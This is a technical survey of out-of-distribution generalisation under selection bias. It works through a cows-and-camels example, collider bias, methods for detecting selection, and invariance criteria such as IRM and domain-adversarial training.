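# Out-of-distribution generalisation under selection bias: when invariant features can be recovered and when spurious features remain

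## How selection and perturbation change a training set

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data from a different distribution than its training data. The two distributions often differ because of selection bias, which means that the training examples were not chosen at random. The model then learns regularities that may hold only among the chosen examples. Researchers study which features remain predictive when the selection changes, and whether a learning method can find them without seeing the new data.

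The usual illustration comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which describes an imagined set of photographs where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A neural network can classify nearly all of these correctly by labelling green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 on an Alpine pasture, but its top five tags for a cow at the seaside were about water and beach, and none was an animal.

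They also measured the effect with camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave at a fixed spot. Their classifier got 19.06% of animal images wrong at sites it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new sites in the same region. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites, so the background can't account for the whole increase. Cropping each picture to the animal roughly halved both error rates, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

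### Factors, features and shifts

Behind each photograph lie latent factors, hidden properties such as the animal's shape or the background, which together produce the pixels. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, write this as a product:

p(factors, image) = p(factors) × p(image | factors)

They assume that the second term is the same everywhere and only the first changes. Their example is a data collector who picks mostly blue ellipses and red hearts. A blue ellipse looks the same in this collection as in any other, but colour now predicts shape.

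An environment is a group of examples that share one collection process, such as the images from one hospital or one camera site. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment under consideration, including the one where the model will be used. It is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the range of environments considered, which someone has to choose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) makes this point with film reviews, where using a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application.

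Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model f with the smallest average loss on the pooled training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). It does not distinguish invariant from spurious features, since both reduce that average. This is harmless when training and test data share a distribution. In *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) define the OOD problem as the case where the two distributions differ and the test distribution is unknown during training. If some test data are available in advance, the task is domain adaptation, which is easier. According to *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026), most machine-learning work on selection bias uses domain adaptation. This approach typically requires observing, in the target data, the variables that cause the shift, which the paper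 calls unrealistic in real-world settings.

A shift can affect the inputs, the labels given the inputs, or both. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the distribution of labels for a given input. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, turn this into an exact sum. Let S = 1 mark an example that entered the training set, and let I(·; ·) be mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. Then

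I(X, Y; S) = I(X; S) + I(Y; S | X)

where the left side is the total distribution shift, the first term on the right is covariate shift and the second is concept shift. If the second term is above zero, a flexible model that fits the training distribution must make errors on the examples that selection left out.

### Selection against perturbation

Selection makes an example's chance of entering the data depend on its factors or its label. Veitch and colleagues describe a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts score in the sample even if it doesn't among all films. In a medical example from Federici and colleagues, a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, fitted only to people who complained of chest pain, overestimates cholesterol at every level of blood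 pressure.

Perturbation changes how a factor arises or is distributed, without changing which examples are kept. For example, a farmer may move a herd to the coast, or a hospital may buy new equipment that changes the stain on its tissue slides. Confounding, where a hidden common cause affects both the label and an irrelevant factor, counts as perturbation whenever the frequency of the common cause changes. In Veitch and colleagues' example, book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes. Sentiment and helpfulness are therefore correlated, and the strength of the correlation depends on how many of the products are books.

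Both words have other uses in the literature. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines "individual selection bias" as a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged, and lists spurious correlation as a separate cause of shift. That definition excludes the film example, where selection also depends on the label. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "selection bias" for a caption that omits a factor of its image and "perturbation bias" for a caption that gets one wrong, such as describing a black cat as red. These biases change an example's caption but don't remove the example from the data.

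### A worked example

Suppose each photograph shows a cow or a camel with equal probability, and let the label Y be the animal. The background A is grass or sand, also with equal probability and independent of Y, so in the full population it carries no information about the animal. We write A = Y when the background matches the animal, meaning grass with a cow or sand with a camel. A core feature C, such as a rough reading of the animal's shape, equals Y 75% of the time whatever the background. A collector then keeps each photograph with probability 0.9 if A = Y and 0.1 otherwise.

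The table below shows the expected counts from an initial 8,000 photographs. Each column heading gives the keeping rate for A = Y, followed by the rate for A ≠ Y.

| | Full population | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = Y, C = Y | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,400 | 300 |
| A = Y, C ≠ Y | 1,000 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| A ≠ Y, C = Y | 3,000 | 300 | 600 | 2,700 |
| A ≠ Y, C ≠ Y | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 900 |
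| Accuracy of following A | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy of following C | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

At rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the collector keeps 4,000 photographs, and the background matches the animal in 3,600 of them. Y, A and C are each still split evenly between their two values in the kept data, so counting cows or grassy backgrounds would not reveal the selection. It is visible only in the relationships between the variables.

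The background A and the core feature C are independent given Y, so the best predictor for these data adds their contributions to the log-odds. The background contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the animal it matches, and the core feature contributes ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Because ln 9 is larger than ln 3, the predictor follows the background when the two disagree, and so gives the same answer as A on every photograph. It is 90% accurate on the kept data, 50% on the full population and 10% if the collector's preference is reversed, while a predictor that used C alone would be 75% accurate in all three. With enough data, ERM finds the predictor that follows the background, because ERM minimises error on the kept data.

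The selection that produces the original case also produces the reversed one, in the photographs the collector discarded. The collector discarded a tenth of the photographs with A = Y and nine tenths of the others, so the discarded pile has exactly the counts in the last column. The model is 90% accurate on the photographs the collector kept and 10% accurate on the discarded ones. It is also overconfident on the discarded ones. When A and C agree, it assigns a probability of 27/28, about 96%, to the animal they both indicate, but in the discarded pile that animal is correct only 25% of the time.

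The kept photographs show both covariate shift and concept shift. Background and core feature match in 70% of them, against 50% of the population, which is covariate shift. For a photograph with a grassy background and a camel-like shape, the probability of "cow" is 75% in the kept data and 25% in the population. This is concept shift, because the same input has the opposite best answer. Using Federici and colleagues' decomposition, the total shift is about 0.53 bits, of which 0.12 are covariate shift and 0.41 are concept shift. For the core feature C alone, both terms are zero.

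Perturbation can produce the same table. Suppose a studio photographs 4,000 animals, keeps every photograph, and matches the painted backdrop to the animal with probability 0.9. The counts are again 2,700, 900, 300 and 100, and no statistical test on these data could distinguish the studio from the collector. Colored MNIST, the image test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits, works like the studio. They flip the label with probability 0.25, then set the digit's colour to agree with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Federici and colleagues treat the same colour correlation as an artefact of selection, which does not weaken their analysis.

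The collector's photographs come from a population in which animal and background are independent, so anyone could go out and photograph the missing cows on sand. The studio's photographs may not have such a population behind them. Selection can also only remove examples of combinations that already occur, whereas a perturbation can create new ones, such as an animal against a purple backdrop. The selection rule in the example is mild because it depends only on A and Y. A rule that also depended on C could distort C's relation to the label, which is a matter for causal analysis.

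Selection can also undo the harm. If we keep every mismatched photograph of the 4,000 and one in nine of the matched ones, 800 remain, A is again useless for predicting the label, and ERM relies on C. This requires knowing which photographs are mismatched, and such group labels are usually missing in practice. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, try to do without them by scoring each example on how training proceeds. They report that ordinary ERM on the examples they select beats other debiasing methods with as little as 10% of the original data. If the training set has no mismatched examples, no subset will help. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes such a training set, which contains only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, so the label could equally mean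 colour or shape.

### What a second environment adds

Suppose a second collector, in another country, is less strict and keeps photographs at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The animal then matches the background 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while it matches the core feature 75% of the time in both. P(Y | C) is therefore unchanged, but P(Y | A) is not. Invariant learning is based on this difference, and prefers features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues express this as a condition on the representation z, the features that a model computes before it predicts, by requiring that the same classifier on top of z be optimal in every environment.

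Pooling the two collections discards this information. In the 8,000 pooled photographs, A is right 85% of the time, which is better than 75%, so ERM still relies on the background. More data of the same kind wouldn't change that. The learner needs a label on each photograph showing which collector it came from.

The same comparison works for perturbations, and for quantities instead of coins. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus further noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. Two training environments set σ² to 10 and to 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables puts most of its weight on X₂, with a coefficient of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. This coefficient changes little between the training environments,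 but the regression is useless in a third environment where something holds X₂ at a million. X₂ is an effect of Y, so fixing its value doesn't change Y or affect the regression on X₁ alone.

If both collectors had used rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the background would match the animal 90% of the time in each environment, as steadily as C does at 75%. Nothing in the data would mark the background as spurious, and if anything it would look like the better invariant feature. It would be invariant if every future environment used those rates too. Splitting a single dataset at random doesn't expose spurious features either, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, because the halves follow the same distribution. They therefore criticise the habit of shuffling data. The digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST mixed them, which removed the information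 about what was stable from writer to writer.

Splitting the data on an arbitrary variable does not solve the problem and can destroy the invariance one is looking for. In the worked example, suppose we divide the first collector's photographs by whether A (the grass) and C (the animal's shape) agree. C is right 96% of the time when they agree and 25% when they disagree, while A falls only from 96% to 75%. Across these two "environments", the grass therefore appears more stable than the animal's shape.

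### What it means to recover a feature

Stability alone is too weak a goal, because a model that always answers "cow" regardless of the photograph has perfectly stable inputs but scores only 50%. To recover an invariant feature, a predictor must use all the information in it and nothing spurious. In the worked example, the only such predictor uses C, ignores A and assigns a probability of 75% to the animal that C indicates.

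Accuracy alone can't confirm this. A predictor whose log-odds are ln 3 for the core feature plus 0.5 for the background gives the same answers as C, because the background term is too small to change them. It therefore scores 75% in every column of the table, even though its confidence still varies with the background.

Cai and colleagues define recovery formally for continuous factors. A representation recovers a block of factors if it is a smooth function of that block only, and if that function is invertible in a small neighbourhood of almost every value. The first condition keeps other factors out, and the second prevents any loss of detail nearby, although two widely separated values may still have the same representation. They add that excluded factors may remain predictable from the representation because they are statistically dependent on the factors it does use. In the kept photographs,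 for example, a representation equal to C, with no access to the background, still allows a correct guess of the background 70% of the time. Being able to predict the background from a model's features therefore does not prove that the model uses the background.

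## Causal analysis: what selection does to the link between features and labels

Whether a core feature such as the animal's shape stays reliable under selection depends on which variables the selection rule uses. Bayes' theorem gives the exact effect. With C for the core feature, Y for the label and S = 1 for a kept example,

P(Y | C, S = 1) = P(Y | C) × P(S = 1 | Y, C) / P(S = 1 | C)

The left side is the relation between C and the label that a model can learn from the kept examples. P(Y | C) is the same relation in the full population. P(S = 1 | Y, C) is the chance that an example with this label and this value of the core feature enters the data, averaged over its other features, including its background. The denominator is the chance that an example with this value of C enters the data, whatever its label, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

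With two labels, the denominator cancels if we write the formula in log-odds:

log-odds of cow in the kept data = log-odds of cow in the population + ln [P(S = 1 | cow, C) / P(S = 1 | camel, C)]

So selection adds a term to the log-odds. C keeps the same relation to the label if that term is zero, which happens when cows and camels of the same apparent shape are equally likely to enter the data. The term does not shrink as the dataset grows. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, distinguish selection bias from ordinary sampling variation because larger samples tend to remedy only the variation.

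The table applies the formula to the population of cows and camels from the worked example, where the shape C agrees with the animal 75% of the time and the background A agrees with it only at chance level.

| Selection depends on | Keeping rates | Cow-like shape is a cow | Camel-like shape is a camel | Background matches the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 for all | 75% | 75% | 50% |
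| C and A | 0.9 if they match, 0.1 if not | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Y and A | 0.9 if they match, 0.1 if not | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Y | 0.8 for cows, 0.2 for camels | 92% | 43% | 50% |
| Y and C | 0.9 if they match, 0.1 if not | 96% | 96% | 50% |
| Y and C | 0.1 if they match, 0.9 if not | 25% | 25% | 50% |

### Collider bias

In a causal diagram, an arrow points from each cause to its effect, so S receives an arrow from every variable that the selection rule uses. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Two causes of a collider that are independent in the population generally become dependent among examples that share the collider's value. All kept examples share the value S = 1.

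*Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data* (Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2023) illustrates this with two independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. If we keep only the pairs whose sum exceeds 1, a small first number must come with a large second one. The correlation among the kept pairs is −1/2, even though neither number affects the other and they have no common cause. The same effect in hospital data is called Berkson's paradox. Patients are in hospital for some reason, so ruling out one possible reason makes the others more likely, even if the conditions are unrelated in the general population.

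The dependence also extends to variables the rule never used. If a collector selects on animal and background, the background becomes dependent on the animal's shape, because shape and animal are related. But among cows alone, background and shape remain independent, because fixing the animal blocks the path between them.

### When selection ignores the label

Suppose a collector can't tell the species, and keeps 90% of the photographs whose background suits the animal's apparent shape and 10% of the rest. Cows and camels with the same shape then have the same chance of entering the data, so the added term is zero. This requires that the background carry no information about the animal once the shape is known, which holds here because the background is random. The background now matches the animal in 70% of the kept photographs, but all of this information comes through the shape, so a model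 that has perfect access to the shape C gains nothing from the background A.

A selection rule that never uses the label can still produce a spurious feature when the model has only imperfect information about the core feature C, as real models usually do. Suppose the model receives a noisy reading of C that is correct 80% of the time. In the kept data, the background matches C 90% of the time, so it is stronger evidence about C than the reading is (ln 9 against ln 4 in log-odds). The best predictor for the kept data therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree. It is 70% accurate on the kept photographs but 50% accurate on the population, while the noisy reading alone would give 65% on both.

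### Selection on the label and the background

The collector who matches backgrounds to animals at rates of 0.9 and 0.1 includes each cow or camel with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever its shape. The added term for C is therefore zero. With A in place of C, the added term is the ln 9 from the worked example, so the background's entire relation to the label comes from the selection rule.

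Selection leaves the link between C and the label unchanged here because the collector keeps both labels equally often and because background and shape are independent among animals of the same species. Either condition can fail. The second would fail if tall grass hid the legs, so that the shape reading was right 60% of the time on grass and 90% on sand, which is still 75% overall. The same collector would then raise the probability that a cow-like shape is a cow to 83%, and lower the probability that a camel-like shape is a camel to 70%.

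### Selection that favours one label

If the collector keeps 80% of cows and 20% of camels regardless of shape, the relation between shape and label still changes, because selection adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds of a cow for every shape. For a cow-like shape, the odds of a cow rise from 3:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%. For a camel-like shape, the odds of a camel fall from 3:1 to 3:4, so the model now classifies it as a cow.

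Subtracting ln 4 from the model's log-odds repairs this damage and restores 75% for both shapes. The correction needs only the ratio of the two keeping rates, which one can calculate from the class proportions without knowing either rate. If cows make up half of the population and 80% of the kept data, the ratio is (0.8/0.2) / (0.5/0.5) = 4. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) allows for such population data in its definition of recoverability, which permits unbiased external data on some of the variables alongside the selected data.

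Even without a correction, a constant shift doesn't change the order in which a model ranks examples from most to least cow-like. The share of kept cows with a cow-like shape also stays at 75%, because the collector chose among cows at random.

### Selection on the label and the core feature together

In the last two rows of the table, selection depends on whether the shape agrees with the animal. The added term now has a different sign for each shape, so no constant shift can remove it. In one collector's data the shape predicts the animal almost perfectly, and in the other's the association is reversed. A third collector, with rates of 0.25 for agreement and 0.75 for disagreement, would make the shape useless for predicting the animal. Across such collectors, the core feature's link to the label is as unstable as the background's was.

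Selection on an unrecorded cause of the label can have the same result, even if the selection rule uses neither the label nor C. Suppose the label equals C unless a hidden factor flips it, which happens 25% of the time. A collector who looks only at the hidden factor, and keeps 90% of the unflipped examples and 10% of the flipped ones, produces the 96% in the table.

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken describe a study of 32 books on the website Goodreads, in which average ratings fell after a book won an award. People who read the book before the award were inclined to like it, while later readers were closer to the general public. The same book received lower ratings because the rule that decided who read it had changed, and that rule depended on an unrecorded cause of the rating.

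### What a causal diagram can guarantee

Even when the keeping rates are unknown, the arrows in the causal graph can show whether P(Y | X) is recoverable, where X stands for the variables that the model sees. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved in 2014 that it is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X, a theorem that *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) restates. The "if" part follows directly from the selection formula. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) illustrates the less obvious "only if" part with a model of women's labour supply, in which the selection bias cannot be removed without stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships, such as those behind the Heckman correction.

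By this criterion, an arrow from the label to S rules out any guarantee. The collector with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 selects on the label but still leaves P(Y | C) intact because the two labels have equal overall rates, which the diagram does not show. Relying on C in that case means relying on this balance, which a slightly different collector would upset. The criterion also explains the noisy shape reading, where the true shape affects both the label and S, so Y and S remain dependent given the model's inputs.

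Results on causal effects have a similar limit to those on prediction. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a general condition for identifying an effect from selected data. If the outcome influences selection, the condition holds only for restricted classes of distributions.

### Looking for selection in a single dataset

The analysis so far assumes that we know the selection rule. We can sometimes infer it from data, but only with extra assumptions, because a direct cause, a hidden common cause and selection all produce a dependence between two variables, as in the example of the studio and the collector.

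One extra assumption is that the population's distribution has a known shape. For example, if heights in the population follow a bell curve but the data stop abruptly at 170 cm, taller people must have been left out. Kaltenpoth and Vreeken study linear selection, where an example enters the data if a weighted sum of its variables exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the population distribution belongs to a known exponential family (a broad class that includes the normal distribution), the data determine both that distribution and the threshold rule. For normal distributions, this still holds when the threshold has normally distributed noise.

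They also have a version that assumes a known set of symmetries, such as mirror symmetry around the mean, instead of a known family. Selection would break these symmetries. This version requires that selection removes some of the population but less than half. Their example with two uniform numbers shows why such assumptions matter. The kept pairs fill a triangle evenly, but a population could have that shape without any selection.

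Observing more variables can also help detect selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables where the only independences are between X₁ and X₄ and between X₂ and X₃, each given the other two variables. Under the standard assumption that independences reflect the causal diagram, this pattern implies selection involving all four.

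Their main result concerns covariances. Suppose four test scores all measure one hidden ability. Each covariance is then a product of two numbers, one for each test, and it follows that

cov(X₁, X₃) × cov(X₂, X₄) = cov(X₁, X₄) × cov(X₂, X₃)

In matrix terms, the table of covariances between the first two tests and the last two has rank 1, meaning that one row is a multiple of the other. Suppose we take four independent normal variables with variance 1 and keep only the examples where X₁ − 2X₂ + 3X₃ − 4X₄ lies between 3 and 10. The kept data are no longer normal, but the covariance of any two variables is −k times the product of their weights in the sum, where k depends on the limits. The same equation therefore holds, whatever the limits are.

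Dai and colleagues extend this to several simultaneous selection rules. They prove that, except at coincidental parameter values, the rank between two groups of variables depends only on the causal diagram with the selection variables added. The population must be linear with normal noise. Each rule must use a weighted sum, but it can add any kind of noise and accept any set of values.

The equation alone doesn't distinguish selection from a hidden ability, since both satisfy it. In larger diagrams, some combinations of ranks are impossible without selection, but Dai and colleagues have no complete list of the distinguishable cases. In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden variables, their method recovered the diagram among the hidden variables better than three alternatives, although they had specified which measurements belonged to which hidden variable. When applied to responses from Canada,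 China and Germany in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, the method suggested that people's trust in others influences whether they respond. This is plausible but can't be checked against a known answer.

### Comparing environments

Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, use several environments to distinguish selection from a hidden common cause. For each variable, they check whether its distribution given its observed direct causes changes between environments. If a hidden common cause changes, this distribution changes only for the variables it directly affects. If a selection rule changes, the distribution changes for every variable that influences selection, whether directly or through other variables.

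The numbers from the cows and camels example can also describe a risk factor C that causes a disease Y. Suppose one hospital records everyone, and another records 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. P(Y | C) differs between the two hospitals, and the share of recorded people with the risk factor rises from 50% at the first to 65% at the second, even though the second doesn't select people by risk factor. A change in a hidden cause of the disease would also alter P(Y | C), but the share with the risk factor would stay at 50%.

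The theorem assumes exactly one hidden variable, whose mechanism is the only one that differs between the two environments, and distributions that vary smoothly with their parameters. It also has exceptions at special parameter values, such as those of the two collectors, one of whom matches backgrounds to animals at rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other at 0.8 and 0.2. Their collections differ only in how closely background follows animal. Given the true diagram, no variable's own distribution changes, so the comparison detects no change.

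Their algorithm, StruBI, tests every variable for changes between every pair of environments and groups the variables that tend to change together. It then computes what fraction of the group's ancestors also belong to the group. If the fraction is at least 0.6, StruBI attributes the group to selection, and otherwise to a hidden common cause. For this step they also assume that changes to different mechanisms are independent and that each mechanism differs in fewer than half of the pairs. If a hidden common cause happened to affect a group together with all its ancestors, StruBI would attribute the group to selection. They defend this as the explanation with fewer arrows in the causal graph.

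The simulations excluded such groups by design and used strong selection, keeping only the top 15% of values, so they are a favourable test. StruBI outperformed five existing methods on them by a wide margin. Another test used real measurements of eleven signalling molecules in immune cells. When one protein, PKC, was hidden, the algorithm reported a hidden common cause. When only the samples with the highest 20% of PKC were kept and PKC was then hidden, the algorithm reported selection and found six of PKC's eight ancestors.

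Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask a narrower question about a recorded attribute A, such as the background, that is correlated with the label. The label may cause the attribute, a hidden factor may cause both, or selection may link them. They propose two tests in sequence:

1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attribute, selection links the two.
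2. If not, check whether the image is independent of the environment given both attribute and label. If it is, the label causes the attribute. Otherwise a hidden factor causes both.

The tests work because fixing a collider, a variable with two causes, makes those causes dependent. When the label causes the attribute, the attribute is a collider between the label and the environment, so fixing it makes the first test fail. Fixing the label as well blocks any further route to the core feature. When the label and the attribute instead share a hidden cause, the label is a collider between that cause and the core feature. Fixing the label then opens a route from the environment to the image, so the second test fails too.

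Kaur and colleagues assume that every attribute is recorded, that all attributes correlated with the label have the same kind of link to it, and that the environment is unrelated to the core features. The last assumption fails if, for example, sex is a core feature and one hospital sees more women than another. The label can then depend on the environment through the core feature under all three explanations. Kaur and colleagues conclude that no test on the observed data can tell these explanations apart, so choosing between them requires knowledge of how the data arose.

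The procedure has another gap, because its first test works only if the selection rule is the same everywhere. The two collectors use different rules, so that given a grassy background, the animal is a cow 90% of the time in one collection and 80% in the other, and the first test fails. The second test succeeds because shape depends only on the animal. The procedure therefore classifies the animal as the cause of the background, as in the studio. Kaur and colleagues' synthetic data for the selected case vary the rule between environments in a similar way, so the first test would fail there too.

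People can find it hard to tell selection from a hidden common cause. Kaur and colleagues discuss a satellite-image dataset in which some regions are over-represented for certain labels because images were easier to collect there. This resembles selection, but they attribute the link between region and label to a hidden common cause, since nobody chose the images by their label.

Experiments can resolve some of these ambiguities. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) considers variables that are perfectly correlated under observation, and experiments that set some of them to chosen values. It shows that, for one pattern of experimental results, selection can't be the whole explanation and the variables must share a common ancestor.

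### Is spurious correlation mainly a collider effect?

In *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that colliders are the correct model of spurious correlation in domain generalisation, the task of predicting in an unseen environment after training on several others. Their collider is the model's learned representation, which they call the embedding, rather than the sampling rule S. Training uses the label, the core feature and the spurious feature to form the embedding, so they draw an arrow from each into it. They then treat the embedding as fixed, which makes the label and the spurious feature dependent.

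They reach this view by rejecting the alternative, that the label and the spurious feature share a hidden common cause. They show that, if this were so, nothing would confound the effect of the core feature on the label, and predictions from the core feature would be stable across environments. But an ordinary model trained on coloured digits, where colour and label agree 90% of the time, does badly once colour no longer predicts the label. They conclude that a hidden common cause can't be the explanation.

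This inference is weak. The stability result concerns a model that already uses only the core feature, and nothing in ordinary training favours such a model. In the studio example, nothing confounds the relation between shape and animal and no one discards a photograph, but ERM still relies on the backdrop. ERM would be expected to fail under either explanation. It is also debatable whether the embedding is a collider in the relevant sense, because a trained model computes it from the image alone and the label influences only the model's weights.

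The remedy that Qin and colleagues propose is to adjust for the spurious feature, here written A:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σₐ P(Y | C, A = a) × P(A = a)

The left side is the distribution the label would have if C were set by intervention. In practice, the method weights each training example by 1 / P(C | A), the inverse of its propensity score, so that rare combinations of core and spurious features count for more. This calculation is correct if A is the only variable that affects both C and Y.

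Weighting fails for the collector who selects on animal and background. In the kept data, C and A match 70% of the time, so matching photographs get a weight of 1/0.7 and the others 1/0.3. After weighting, shape and background are independent, but the background still matches the animal 86% of the time, and the shape's accuracy has dropped from 75% to 61%. Weights that depend only on C and A also can't change P(Y | C, A), so a model flexible enough to learn this distribution from both features would learn the same predictor with or without the weights.

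To apply the method to images, Qin and colleagues separate the two kinds of feature by assuming that fine detail (high spatial frequencies) carries the core feature and smooth variation (low frequencies) carries the spurious one. They then cluster each kind to estimate the propensity scores. The assumption suits coloured digits better than images with blades of grass, which are fine detail but spurious. They also add training images that keep their label but take some of their low-frequency content from another image, which weakens the link between that content and the label.

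Adding the full package to two existing methods raised their average accuracy over six benchmarks from 72.3% to 73.4% and from 74.0% to 74.8%. On coloured digits, the first method reached 62.5% with the full package, 61.8% without the borrowed content and 60.5% without the weighting. The full package's result varied by 2.5 points between runs, so these differences are too small to support the claim that the weighting helps, let alone the causal account behind it.

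## What each invariance criterion can and cannot guarantee

Weighting the examples is one way to keep a model from using a spurious feature. Many methods instead require some property of the model's representation z to stay the same across environments, though which property varies by method. Each requirement suits some selection rules but penalises the feature one wants to keep under others.

### Why a model must give up information

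Federici and colleagues use concept shift, I(Y; S | X), to set a lower limit on a model's combined error on the kept and the discarded examples, which serve as training and test data. They measure a model's error by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities, which is the number of bits by which its average log loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor. For any model,

training error + test error ≥ I(Y; S | X) / (1 − α)

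where α is the share of the smaller group, kept or discarded. The reason is that one model can't match two different sets of probabilities. If we weight the two errors by the sizes of the groups, their sum is at least the concept shift, and neither weight exceeds 1 − α.

In the worked example, a collector keeps 90% of the photographs whose background A matches the animal and 10% of the others. The concept shift is 0.41 bits and α is one half, so the errors on the kept and discarded photographs must add up to at least 0.82 bits. Ordinary training (ERM) has zero error on the kept photographs but an error of 2.05 bits on the discarded ones. A predictor that uses only the core feature C, the animal's shape, reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.41 bits on each set.

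The predictor that uses C is therefore worse than ERM on the training data. In the kept photographs, A and C together carry 0.60 bits of information about the animal, but C alone carries only 0.19. Some such loss is unavoidable, because if z preserved everything that helps to predict the training labels, the best classifier on z would reproduce the training probabilities, and all the error would occur on the test data.

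Discarding information is necessary but not sufficient, because the model may discard the wrong part. The information bottleneck, a method that limits how much information z carries about the input, does not distinguish between stable and unstable features. If z could keep only A or C in the kept photographs, the method would select A, which carries 0.53 bits about the animal. That would increase the concept shift from 0.41 to 0.53 bits, whereas keeping only C would reduce it to zero. Federici and colleagues calculate the same pattern for coloured digits, where the concept shift is 0.22 nats for colour and digit together, 0.28 for colour alone and zero for the digit alone (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

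For a representation that is a fixed function of the input, they separate the test error into two parts:

test error = information lost in computing z + error of the classifier given z

When the model uses only C, the whole test error of 0.41 bits is lost information. Its classifier gives the right probabilities for anyone who sees C and nothing else. They also bound the distance between the classifier and the true test probabilities at each value of z, using a symmetric measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

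√JSD ≤ √(concept shift at z / 2α) + √(training error at z / 2)

A model therefore predicts well given z if it fits the training data and z has little concept shift. The bound applies only to values of z that occur in both training and test data. If a value never occurs in training, the training data don't determine its label probabilities, so nothing limits the error.

### Three criteria

A learner can't calculate the concept shift of z directly, because the training data don't include the discarded examples. But each training example is labelled with its environment e, so most invariant methods minimise the training loss plus a penalty that involves e, weighted by λ. The three common penalties correspond to three criteria.

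| Criterion | Condition on z | Quantity that must be zero | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | z has the same distribution in every environment | I(e; z) | DANN, MMD, CORAL |
| Sufficiency | The label has the same probabilities given z in every environment | I(Y; e \| z) | IRM, VREx |
| Separation | Among examples with the same label, z has the same distribution in every environment | I(e; z \| Y) | CDANN, C-MMD |

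DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from z, and trains the representation to prevent it from succeeding. MMD and CORAL instead match statistics of z between environments, such as its average or its covariances. CDANN and C-MMD apply DANN and MMD separately for each label. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires one classifier to be optimal in all environments, which is a weaker condition than sufficiency. VREx penalises differences in average loss between environments, and Federici and colleagues associate it with both sufficiency and independence. Research on fair classification uses the same three criteria, with a protected attribute such as sex in place of e.

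One identity connects them:

I(e; z | Y) + I(e; Y) = I(e; Y | z) + I(e; z)

Both sides equal the information that e carries about z and Y together. The left side counts the information about Y first and then what e adds about z, while the right side starts with z.

If every environment has the same proportion of each label, then I(e; Y) = 0, and separation is equivalent to independence and sufficiency combined. If the proportions differ, independence and sufficiency can't both hold, because their penalties add up to at least I(e; Y). For example, suppose cows make up 80% of the animals at one site and 20% at another. If z had the same distribution at both sites, and any given value of z implied the same probability of a cow at both, then the two sites would have the same share of cows.

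Independence and separation also conflict in this case. If cows look the same at both sites, and camels do too, the site with a larger share of cows must also have a larger share of cow-like shapes. With two labels, z can satisfy both criteria only if it carries no information about the label.

### Guarantees and their premises

Federici and colleagues prove a guarantee for sufficiency under the premise that selection depends only on e and on independent noise:

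I(Y; S | z) ≤ I(Y; e | z)

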